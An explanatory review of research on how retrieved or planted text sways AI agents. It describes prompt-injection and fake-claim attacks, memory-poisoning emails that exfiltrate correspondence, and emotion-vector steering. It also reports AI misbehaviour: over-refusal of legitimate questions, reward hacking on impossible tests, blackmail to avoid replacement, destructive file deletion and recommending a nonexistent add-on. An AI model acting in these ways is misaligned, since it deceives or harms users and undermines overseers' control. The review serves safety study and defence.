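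Even pages that opposed the harmful act raised the score to 2.25. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat until it was given a page telling fire wardens how to respond to an emergency. The page contained no threat to copy. Nawal and colleagues think that giving a model text about a subject makes it more likely to use information it already has about that subject. When they hid the subject's key words but kept the page's opposition to the act, the model refused again. Opposing pages had a much smaller effect on most of the six closed models they tested, raising the score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet.

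The timing of retrieval also affected the score, which fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the agent fetched the page in response to an earlier, harmless message and received the harmful request only afterwards. Nawal and colleagues suggest that an agent is less likely to refuse the rest of a harmful request once it has started on it by fetching a page.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the content of the documents more carefully in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, so a lower number is safer.

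| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents without the answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Random documents produced the fewest correct answers, so extra text alone did not make the models less cautious. Some of this apparent safety came from models saying that the documents didn't contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these replies separately from refusals on safety grounds. The same distinction would help in studies of over-refusal.

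They also had automated judges rate how harmful each response was. Related documents without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful responses only for Qwen2.5 7B. This agrees quite well with AgentREVEAL on the models the two studies share, although most models in AgentREVEAL became less cautious after reading even an opposing page. Opposing pages there raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93 and Gemma 3 12B's did not rise.

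### How retrieval can push both ways

Retrieval can cause unnecessary refusals and also prevent necessary ones, because the two groups of studies start from opposite ends. A simplified rule shows why. Suppose a model refuses when

r + c > t

where r is how dangerous the request looks, c is what the retrieved text adds or subtracts, and t is the model's threshold. Let t be 10. Entering a delivery date might have an r of 1, a question about storing toxic chemicals an r of 8, and a request for bomb instructions an r of 13. These numbers are invented.

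A passage that makes the task look dangerous might add 3. The model would then refuse the question about storing chemicals and respond to the other two requests as before. A passage that supplies an answer, or makes answering seem like routine research, might subtract 4. The model would then answer the bomb request, and its other two responses would not change. A study of harmless tasks that models nearly always complete can therefore detect only unnecessary refusals, and a study of harmful requests that models nearly always refuse can detect only a loss of caution.

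The thresholds also differ between models. Llama 3.1 8B, which refused many benign questions in RAGREFUSE, had one of the lowest harm scores in AgentREVEAL. A company that picks a very cautious model to resist harmful requests may get one that a threatening email can stop more easily. Testing the same models on harmless and harmful requests, with the same pages, would show how strong this trade-off is.

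If this is right, insults in an email should rarely stop an agent from entering a delivery date, because the task is so far below the threshold for refusal. TabooRAG blocks ordinary questions with text claiming that the answer itself is dangerous, which an insult doesn't do. A threat of violence in the email could have a larger effect.

### How small risks add up

A small chance of refusal can still matter when an agent reads many documents. Suppose a task requires 20 documents and each has a 3% chance of triggering a refusal that ends the task. The chance that at least one does so is

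1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46

so the agent would fail to finish about 46% of its tasks. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance of refusal per document | 5 documents | 20 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |

The 3% is an assumption, not a measured rate for hostile email. The calculation also assumes that every document carries the same risk, that one refusal ends the task, and that each document's effect is independent of the others.

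Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because refusals may cluster in sensitive tasks. In the extreme case, where either every document in a task triggers a refusal or none does, the agent would fail only 3% of its tasks, however many documents it read. Documents in the same context can also affect one another. Sullutrone and colleagues found that refusal rates generally fell as they added passages, possibly because harmless passages drew attention away from the unsafe ones. Refusals rose again when more of the passages were unsafe.

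When Sullutrone and colleagues retrieved one hadith passage per prompt, 60 prompts included a passage flagged as unsafe. With 20 passages per prompt, the number rose to 1,556. The number of refused prompts can therefore grow even while the refusal rate among prompts with a flagged passage falls.

The harm also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. If it skips the document and carries on, the 3% risk per document means it misses an average of 0.6 documents in every set of 20. It would finish all its tasks, but some of its summaries would leave out a supplier's message, and the buyer might not know anything was missing.

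## Tests of planted claims and planted commands

Planted text can make an agent refuse a task, but far more research covers text that redirects the agent with a command or a false claim. None of these experiments tests abuse on its own, but they show how strongly agents respond to commands and false claims, and a few allow a rough estimate of how much harsh wording adds to the effect.

### Planted commands against recent models

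Planted commands now seldom work against the strongest models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3%.

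In Anthropic's agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Success rates depend heavily on where the agent works and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat gives February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached 79% after eight. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeed within a few attempts on some tasks and almost never on others, so the average is a poor estimate for any one task.

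An agent seldom needs to follow commands in retrieved text, so developers can train the model to ignore them. They can't do the same with factual claims, which are usually what the agent opened the page to find.

### A fabricated hazard

Zendel and colleagues compared planted commands with planted claims on the same pages. They wrote 50 requests for a recommendation for each of ten kinds of travel service, including diving centres, jeep tours, taxi drivers and wineries. For every request, the model read one page of reviews and listings, a few thousand tokens long. A quarter of the reviews came from the attacker, who wanted the model to recommend a fictional company called LocalGems. Another language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 100 of its judgments agreed with 90.

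| Planted text | Answers naming LocalGems as the main or only choice |
|---|---|
| Commands to the model | 66.0% |
| Reviews alleging a safety hazard | 60.4% |
| Reviews alleging ethical misconduct | 8.2% |
| Friendly reviews of LocalGems | 6.8% |
| None | 0.7% |

The hazard reviews worked almost as often as the commands, and filters that look for commands let most of the reviews through. The rows for the commands and the misconduct reviews cover four models, but the rows for the friendly reviews and the untouched page cover only three of those four.

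All six models in the study read the hazard reviews. They also read reviews that claimed an official body had endorsed LocalGems, and reviews that compared LocalGems with its rivals on concrete details, such as price and the guide's qualifications.

| Model | Hazard | Comparison | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
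| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The comparison reviews were the most effective kind on four of the six models, although they contained nothing alarming. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least affected by all three kinds, and only the hazard reviews influenced it more than occasionally.

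The hazard reviews worked by making models rule out the other companies. The judge found this reasoning in 97–99% of successful hazard attacks on four models and 70–75% on the other two. It found the same reasoning in no more than 28% of successful comparisons, where the model usually kept every company as an option and ranked LocalGems first. The judge and the human checker agreed less well on these reasons than on the outcomes. Zendel and colleagues think that models trained to avoid harm are quick to reject an option that sounds dangerous. TabooRAG exploits the same caution to make models refuse to answer a question.

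#### Browsers and search

Zendel and colleagues also put a poisoned page online and asked four commercial browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

| Browser agent | Hazard reviews | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

The gap for Edge and Comet is far too large to be chance, but the gap for Codex is only four successes against none, which could be chance. All the trials used a single page, so the percentages might be quite different on another page.

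In these trials the agent always saw the planted reviews. To find out how often a search would return them, Zendel and colleagues built collections of nine or ten review pages for taxi drivers and jeep tours, then planted hazard reviews on two pages in each collection. They tested BM25, which matches keywords, and a dense retriever, which compares the meaning of the request and the page. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then answered from the pages returned. The table gives averages over the two services, so the columns don't multiply exactly.

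| Retriever | Pages returned | Searches that found a planted page | Success once found | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 59% | 61.8% | 30% |
| BM25 | 3 | 89% | 66.0% | 57% |
| BM25 | 5 | 98% | 51.4% | 50% |
| Dense | 1 | 1% | Too few cases | 1% |
| Dense | 3 | 5% | 20.0% | 1% |
| Dense | 5 | 70% | 49.0% | 31% |

The attack succeeded 98% of the time when the model received the attacker's page directly. Clean pages alongside the planted one therefore weakened the attack, but the choice of retriever had a much larger effect.

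Once a page reaches the model, a few planted reviews are usually enough to sway its choice. On a jeep-tour page with 120 reviews, four planted ones succeeded 74% of the time and 32 succeeded 78%. Most of that difference came from Grok 4.3, whose rate rose from 52% to 64%, because Gemini nearly always chose LocalGems with either number. Moving the planted reviews from the top of the page to the middle or bottom lowered the success rate by at most 9.8 points.

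### How far an accusation can stand in for hostility

The misconduct reviews are the closest thing in this research to a test of hostile text. They condemn a business without alleging any physical danger, and they appear in the same place and number as the hazard reviews. They did only 1.4 points better than the friendly reviews. With about 2,000 answers in one group and 1,500 in the other, the true difference probably lies between zero and three points. If condemnation alone strongly influenced the models, the difference should have been larger.

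The hazard reviews also contain accusations. In one published example, the model justified its choice by citing misconduct by guides and a company cover-up as well as danger to customers. Adding danger to an accusation therefore seems to have raised its success rate from 8.2% to about 60%.

Friendly text shows a similar gap. The comparisons and the friendly reviews both praised LocalGems, but the comparisons made specific claims about what it did better. Across the three models tested on both, the comparisons succeeded 52% of the time on average and the friendly reviews 6.8%. The detail of the claims made a difference of about 45 points.

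The misconduct reviews have several weaknesses as a test of hostility, though. A model might treat misconduct as a factual claim and give it less weight than price, without reacting to hostility at all. The reviews also attack a travel company, whereas an abusive email attacks the agent or the person it works for. Finally, the test measures only redirection. If the accusations made a model refuse to recommend any company, or switch from a good legitimate company to a mediocre one, the attack would count as a failure even though the customer would have received worse advice.

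The test also doesn't show how much the alarming language of the hazard reviews contributed. One published example has a title in capital letters, describes a family in an emergency and warns readers not to trust the company. Zendel and colleagues didn't test the same hazard in flat prose, like an entry in an inspector's report. The flat version might work just as well, or even better, since inspectors' reports seldom use alarming language.

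### Commands and claims in the same hiding place

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares commands with claims more sharply. The researchers gave 44 requests about health, finance, law and consumer technology to agents built on 13 models. The agents searched a copy of real web results to which the researchers had added their own pages. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

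In two of the six versions, the planted material was hidden in parts of the page that software reads but people don't see. One contained a command to the agent, and the other contained false evidence written in the third person. Both had the same visible page and hiding places.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
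| False search summary for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| A page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden evidence worked more often than hidden commands, but both usually failed. Pages that looked trustworthy or seemed to confirm one another succeeded far more often. Chen and colleagues designed these pages to resemble ordinary search results, so strong language was unnecessary. Across all six versions, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

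The most effective attacks used several sources. With Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39% with one supporting page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing the agent more copies of a single institution's page had no such effect. But each additional source also brought new text, which might explain the rise. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), agents read and voted on one another's posts. When agents saw adversarial posts the same number of times, spreading the posts across several sources had no reliable advantage over using one. So it's uncertain whether twenty angry reviewers would influence an agent more than one who posts as much as all twenty combined.

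#### Partial effects and excessive caution

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the attacks had shifted answers that didn't endorse the attacker's product. A judge rated each answer's shift towards the attacker's aim from 0 to 1. When the fake authority and its citations failed to win a recommendation, the answer still shifted by at least 0.3 in 15.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% for failed hidden commands. A study of hostile text that counted only complete successes could miss such shifts.

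A model that distrusts what it reads may resist false claims but also fail to help its user. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents, without planting anything. Sonnet gave no useful answer to any of ten questions, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. But when the researchers planted three pages about an add-on that didn't exist, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to install it, while Sonnet refused every time.

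In Schlichtkrull's test, an agent doing research for a user received a misleading document and decided whether to include it in a summary. Across 60 invented scenarios, the 19 models included between 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3% of the documents, with an average of 88%. A model that includes every document, true or false, would score 100%, so these figures partly measure how readily a model includes anything. They also don't show whether an agent would act on the false claim.

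### False facts in plain language

A model can accept a false claim without persuasive wording if the claim arrives as the output of a tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from a web search, another AI agent that summarized documents, and a program that did arithmetic. (This is a different Yang from the researcher who compared edits with paraphrases.) The table shows how often a plausible false result appeared in the final answer. The last column covers only items that the model answered correctly without a tool.

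| Tool | All items | Items the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Every model could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several gave a different name when given altered search results. When the results gave an answer that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

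Resistance to planted commands offers little protection against planted false claims. On a smaller set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible false search results. Yet Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 only 5.5% of the time with 15 attempts. The gap is very large, though the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

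In their reasoning, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the arithmetic runs in which they adopted a wrong number. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning to the user. An agent's visible doubts about a text are therefore weak evidence that the text won't affect its answer. Similarly, an insult could still affect the answer of an agent that recognizes it as irrelevant.

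How a text reaches the model can also matter. When six models received wrong arithmetic from a tool, they adopted it 40.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers and 3.8% when the numbers appeared as background material in the prompt. The models adopted false search results at similar rates through all three routes, between 75% and 83%. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the route may not explain the whole gap in arithmetic. Most experiments on emotional wording put it in the user's message, and these results make it risky to assume that the same words would have the same effect in a tool's output.

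#### One line on a product page

The short lines that Cherep and colleagues added to product pages also worked by supplying information. Two of the ten gave unwelcome news, one that a newer version of the product existed and the other that the buyer couldn't return it. Both made agents significantly less likely to choose the product, although the wording was civil. An angry review of the product would often contain such facts, and an agent might respond to those facts alone.

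Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people, but their evidence for these lines is mixed. Thirty people each made 50 choices between products that differed in price and rating, and the lines shifted their choices by 9.9 percentage points. On the same pairs, the 17 models' choices shifted by an average of 14.8 points, but nine models shifted less than the people did. The largest effect, 62.1 points for GPT-4o, came from pairs with equal prices and ratings, which the people didn't see.

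The order in which an agent viewed two products also affected its choice. When the products had equal ratings and prices, GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first by 93 points, while most of the other models favoured the second. This is another reason to hold position constant in tests of tone.

### Calm posts and heated ones

Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, controlled the intensity of the planted text, though for a different purpose. Agents read a feed of posts about remote work and then chose a company policy. An earlier version of the study had found large shifts after one-sided feeds, but the posts on each side also differed in style and relevance, so the cause was unclear.

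For the new version, a model wrote 100 posts that ranged from strong support for office work to strong support for remote work. At each level of opinion, five posts were calm, five measured, five heated and five inflammatory. Each agent read 50 posts and then chose full-time office work, a hybrid arrangement or remote work. One-sided feeds contained 40 posts from one side and 10 neutral ones, with the same mix of intensity whichever side they favoured.

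The small model Llama 3.2 3B chose remote work in all 50 runs after a balanced feed, but chose the hybrid arrangement in 34 of 50 runs after a feed that favoured the office. Rearranging the posts in a balanced feed had no significant effect. Gemma 4 chose the hybrid arrangement in all 300 runs, whatever it read. Usman also tested three versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex on six decisions each. A long one-sided set of posts did not significantly change any single decision.

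Both sides were equally heated, so anger on one side can't explain Llama's shift. The cause was the balance of opinion in what it read. The experiment doesn't measure what anger adds, because no agent read only calm or only inflammatory posts. The collection contains ten calm and ten inflammatory posts in favour of the office, so comparing their effects would be simple. The model that wrote the posts also labelled them, so people would first need to check that the posts sound as heated as their labels suggest and that both sets make equally good arguments.

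Reading even a balanced set of documents changed models' decisions. Usman gave seven open models equal numbers of documents on each side and compared their choices with those they made after reading nothing. On a scale from 0 (office) to 2 (remote), the average change ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. Tests of hostile posts would therefore also need a matched control.

### Demanding emails and polite ones

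*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) compared forceful and courteous emails in attacks on office assistants with long-term memory. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation, and the assistant saves its content. That content later influences the assistant when the user makes an ordinary request. In one scenario, the attacker wanted the assistant to send copies of the user's correspondence to an outsider.

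The researchers wrote 16 scenarios, each in a demanding and a polite version, and tested them on five memory systems, each running on four models. Polite wording did not prevent the attack. In the main results, which mostly concern the polite emails, the assistants saved the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

Which version worked better depended on the attacker's goal:

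- Demanding emails were most effective at corrupting the assistant's information and at having it secretly copy messages to an outsider. Some combinations of model and memory system reached 100%. These emails were least effective at making assistants reveal private information.
- Polite emails were about as good at extracting private information as at the first two goals. They were much worse at making an assistant exceed its authority, for example by sending emails without the user's approval. Assistants tended to treat a polite request as optional.

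The effect of wording also depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the polite versions were less effective at corrupting information and copying messages, while with the other three models, polite wording raised some rates and lowered others. Torres and colleagues don't give an overall rate for each version, but these results don't suggest a general advantage for harsh wording. Demanding emails were also riskier for the attacker, because a model asked to look for planted commands spotted far more of them than of the polite ones.

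The published pair of emails differs in content as well as tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The demanding email orders the assistant to copy an outside address on all correspondence. The polite one asks the assistant to include the owner of that address and falsely describes her as a new colleague, which makes the request seem reasonable. Demanding language also isn't necessarily hostile, since a manager's firm instruction might sound the same without insulting anyone.

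Torres and colleagues also tried a standard injection that was not disguised as normal office business. It worked 92% of the time against the memory system ExpeL and 1–22% of the time against another, MemoryOS, but nearly always failed against the other three. ExpeL, which saves past actions as examples to follow, also resisted the disguised emails best. The way a system stores text can therefore affect which kind of attack succeeds, which makes it harder to say whether commands or claims work better in general.

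### What this implies for insults

In these experiments, a specific false claim often changed the rate at which agents made a particular choice by tens of percentage points. Planted commands could do the same to weaker models but seldom worked against the strongest. Harsh wording had no comparable effect in the experiments that could at least partly isolate it. Accusations of misconduct were at most a few percentage points more effective than praise, and demanding emails were not consistently more effective than polite ones.

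Insults point to no particular choice, so they should be a weak tool for redirecting an agent. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has to recommend a supplier. A calm, false report that a rival's parts failed a safety inspection would probably harm the rival far more than a page of abuse. If a page contained both, the false report would probably cause most of the harm, and the abuse might make it less believable.

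There is much less evidence on degradation. Yang and colleagues counted wrong answers directly, but they used false facts in neutral language. Most of the other studies counted only the outcome the attacker wanted and would have missed other errors. The evidence therefore makes a large effect of insults on an agent's choices unlikely but leaves open whether insults make the agent more careless.

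## Measurements of emotion representations inside models

Hostile text might change an agent's internal activity even when its answers stay the same. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions, and artificially strengthening the patterns changes what a model does. They have not shown that an insulting email or web page strengthens these patterns enough to cause errors.

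### How researchers found emotion vectors

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity at every layer and averaged it from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then calculated a vector for each emotion e:

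v(e) = average activity in stories about e − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. To reduce the remaining variation unrelated to emotion, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations. They found the main directions in which that activity varied, enough to account for half of the variation, and removed them from every vector. Each resulting emotion vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. A vector is active when the model's activity points strongly in its direction.

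The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, and the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose. A calm but false claim about a safety hazard might therefore activate this vector more than a page of insults would.

### Steering a model with an emotion

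Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes:

new activity = original activity + s × n × v

Here v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, n is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and s is the steering strength.

Anthropic first used steering to test the model's preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model to choose one from every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74), and those that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71).

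The researchers then steered the model at a strength of 0.5 while it read the words describing half of the activities. The "hostile" vector lowered those activities' scores by an average of 303 points, and "blissful" raised them by 212. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an unsteered activity would win about 15% with "hostile" added and about 77% with "blissful". The two vectors moved the scores in opposite directions, so general damage to the model can't explain both results.

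This is the steering experiment that most resembles reading, because the researchers changed only how the model processed a description. It suggests that an agent choosing between suppliers might be less likely to choose one that had sent an angry email. But at the strength used, 0.5, the researchers added a vector half as large as the model's typical activity across several layers.

In the first of two experiments on misbehaviour, the model worked on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The researchers measured how often it resorted to reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. The rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as they added more of the "desperate" vector. Adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

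In the second experiment, the model played a company's email assistant. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios without steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives the rate as 72% with steering toward "desperate" and zero with steering toward "calm". The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely uses blackmail.

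Anger had a less consistent effect. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

Steering doesn't always produce visible signs of emotion. Reducing "calm" made the model cheat more often on programming tasks and write outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. An agent affected by hostile text might therefore not sound upset.

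### Does the emotion last?

Anthropic found that the emotion vectors follow the current words rather than a lasting mood. Part of the evidence comes from eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. In one, the user complained that the last answer had been useless and a waste of time. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with their values just before the reply (r = 0.11). In all eight cases, including the complaint, the "loving" vector became much more active just before the reply.

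The values just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content well (r = 0.87), while those at the end of the user's message predicted it less well (r = 0.59). The model may have kept the user's emotion separate from that of its own reply, but the two were still substantially correlated.

The model also appears to use the same emotion representations for users, fictional characters and the assistant. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, regardless of who they are. An active "angry" vector may therefore reflect only the supplier's anger. In the blackmail experiment, the "desperate" vector became active while the model read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and again when the model reasoned about its own replacement.

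Another of Anthropic's tests shows that a model's representation of emotion from earlier text can persist through neutral text. In two versions of a prompt, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's early layers, the difference between the versions mostly disappeared once the wording became the same. In the late layers, a small difference remained throughout the party description and became large again just before the reply.

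In that example, though, the state of the marriage was relevant to the user's question about the party. The test doesn't show whether a model carries emotion forward when the emotion is irrelevant to the task, as an insult from one supplier is to a delivery date in another supplier's email.

An abusive email could still affect an agent after the emotion vector it activated becomes inactive. When a model generates a token, a mechanism called attention lets it use its stored representations of earlier tokens. Anthropic notes that a model can keep track of emotions this way without a continuously active "mood". As long as the email stays in the agent's context, the model can draw on its representation of the abuse at any later step.

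Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured how long a user's emotion remains detectable in a model's internal activity. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, short messages in the style of Reddit comments, and trained a classifier to identify each message's emotion from that activity at different points in the reply. The classifier could detect the emotion for hundreds of tokens, and anger and fear lasted longest.

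The replies rarely sounded angry. Another model rated 18% of Qwen's replies to angry messages as angry, and 16% of Llama's. The classifier may have detected the replies' soothing tone, since models tend to stay sympathetic for a long time when a user is upset. Zhang and Zhong offer much the same explanation. An agent that reads an angry email and then makes a tool call has no soothing reply to write, so the signal might fade sooner.

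### From a pathway to an attack

Steering shows that emotion-related activity inside a model can affect its behaviour. For hostile text to work as an attack, it would also have to produce that activity, and enough of it would have to remain when the agent makes its decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that steering an emotion representation by 10 units raises an agent's error rate by 20 percentage points. An insulting email raises the representation's activity by 3 units while the agent reads it, but only 0.5 units of that increase remain when the agent enters the delivery date. If the effect is proportional to the activity at that point, the insult raises the error rate by one percentage point. Published steering experiments estimate how a given change in activity affects behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how much an insulting email changes that activity.

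The effect of amplifying a pattern of activity inside a model may not be proportional to the amplification. Anger had an irregular effect on blackmail, and researchers at Anthropic found a similar reversal in another model, Claude Mythos Preview, when they amplified a pattern associated with unsafe code. In some settings, moderate amplification made the model more likely to misbehave, while stronger amplification made it stop and refuse.

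When an agent reads an insult, its activations contain information about who wrote the insult and whom it is aimed at, as well as the anger itself. The model can use that information to treat the anger as someone else's. Steering adds an emotion vector without this information.

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) used ordinary messages instead of steering. A very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, attempted programming tasks with impossible requirements and then received feedback worded in one of eight ways. Usman compared the model's internal activity after each wording with that after calm feedback. The table also shows how many of the 20 replies to each wording contained language associated with taking shortcuts.

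| Wording of the feedback | Difference from calm wording in internal activity | Replies with shortcut language |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 41.0 | 3 of 20 |
| Need for approval | 39.2 | 0 of 20 |
| Curiosity | 34.8 | 0 of 20 |
| Threat | 27.8 | 2 of 20 |
| Encouragement | 24.6 | 0 of 20 |
| Shame | 24.3 | 0 of 20 |
| Pressure | 24.1 | 11 of 20 |

The size of the change in the model's internal activity did not predict its behaviour. The pressure message changed the activity least but produced by far the most shortcut language, probably because it told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. The shaming message, which said that others had solved similar problems easily, was the closest to an insult and produced no shortcut language. A message expressing friendly curiosity changed the activity more than a threat did.

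Each wording got only 20 replies, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Usman also measured the activity at the end of the model's reply, so the figures partly reflect what the model had just written. Even so, the figures are a reason not to treat a large internal reaction to hostile text as evidence of harm.

### Replications in smaller models

Other researchers have found similar emotion vectors in openly available models. They often check whether the directions in which the vectors vary most match human ratings of emotions, such as valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The table shows the correlations.

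| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, before assistant training | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 |

The second row comes from Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which follows Anthropic's published method most closely. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a separate direction only with all 171 emotions and only in some layers. The last two rows come from van der Ben, Baur and colleagues' *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) and show the best result from any layer. With stories written by Apertus instead of Gemma, the arousal correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026)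 used a different method, based on classifying Reddit comments, and also found an arrangement similar to human ratings in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

These results show that models organize emotions much as people do, which is not very surprising by itself. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the representations of individual words, before the model had processed them in context. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested steering.

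Jeong tested steering on nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. According to an independent classifier, the emotion of the generated text shifted as expected in 37 of 40 scenarios. This is good evidence that steering changes how a small model writes, but Jeong did not test whether it makes the model worse at a task. Strong steering can also break a model. One version of Llama 3.2 produced garbled text at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of the strength used in Anthropic's preference test, though Jeong steered every layer.

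The finding most relevant to hostile text, that the vectors follow the current words, has less support outside Claude. Hollowell couldn't check it in Gemma because the recordings lacked a necessary measurement. Hollowell also tried to identify the intended emotion in 12 short messages by picking the most active vector, and got none right. After an adjustment for some vectors always being more active than others, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all 12 cases, but Hollowell made this adjustment only after the first attempt had failed.

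### Does negative emotion come before misbehaviour?

If hostile text activates negative emotion vectors, those vectors could make an agent behave better or worse. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes tests of the model, contains evidence of both effects.

One part of the research examines destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. Researchers took records of real programming sessions, cut them off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue. Steering with positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering with negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive vectors also tended to be more active before destructive actions than before harmless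 pauses to think. The researchers suggest that positive emotion makes the model more likely to act, while negative emotion makes it more likely to stop and consider the risks.

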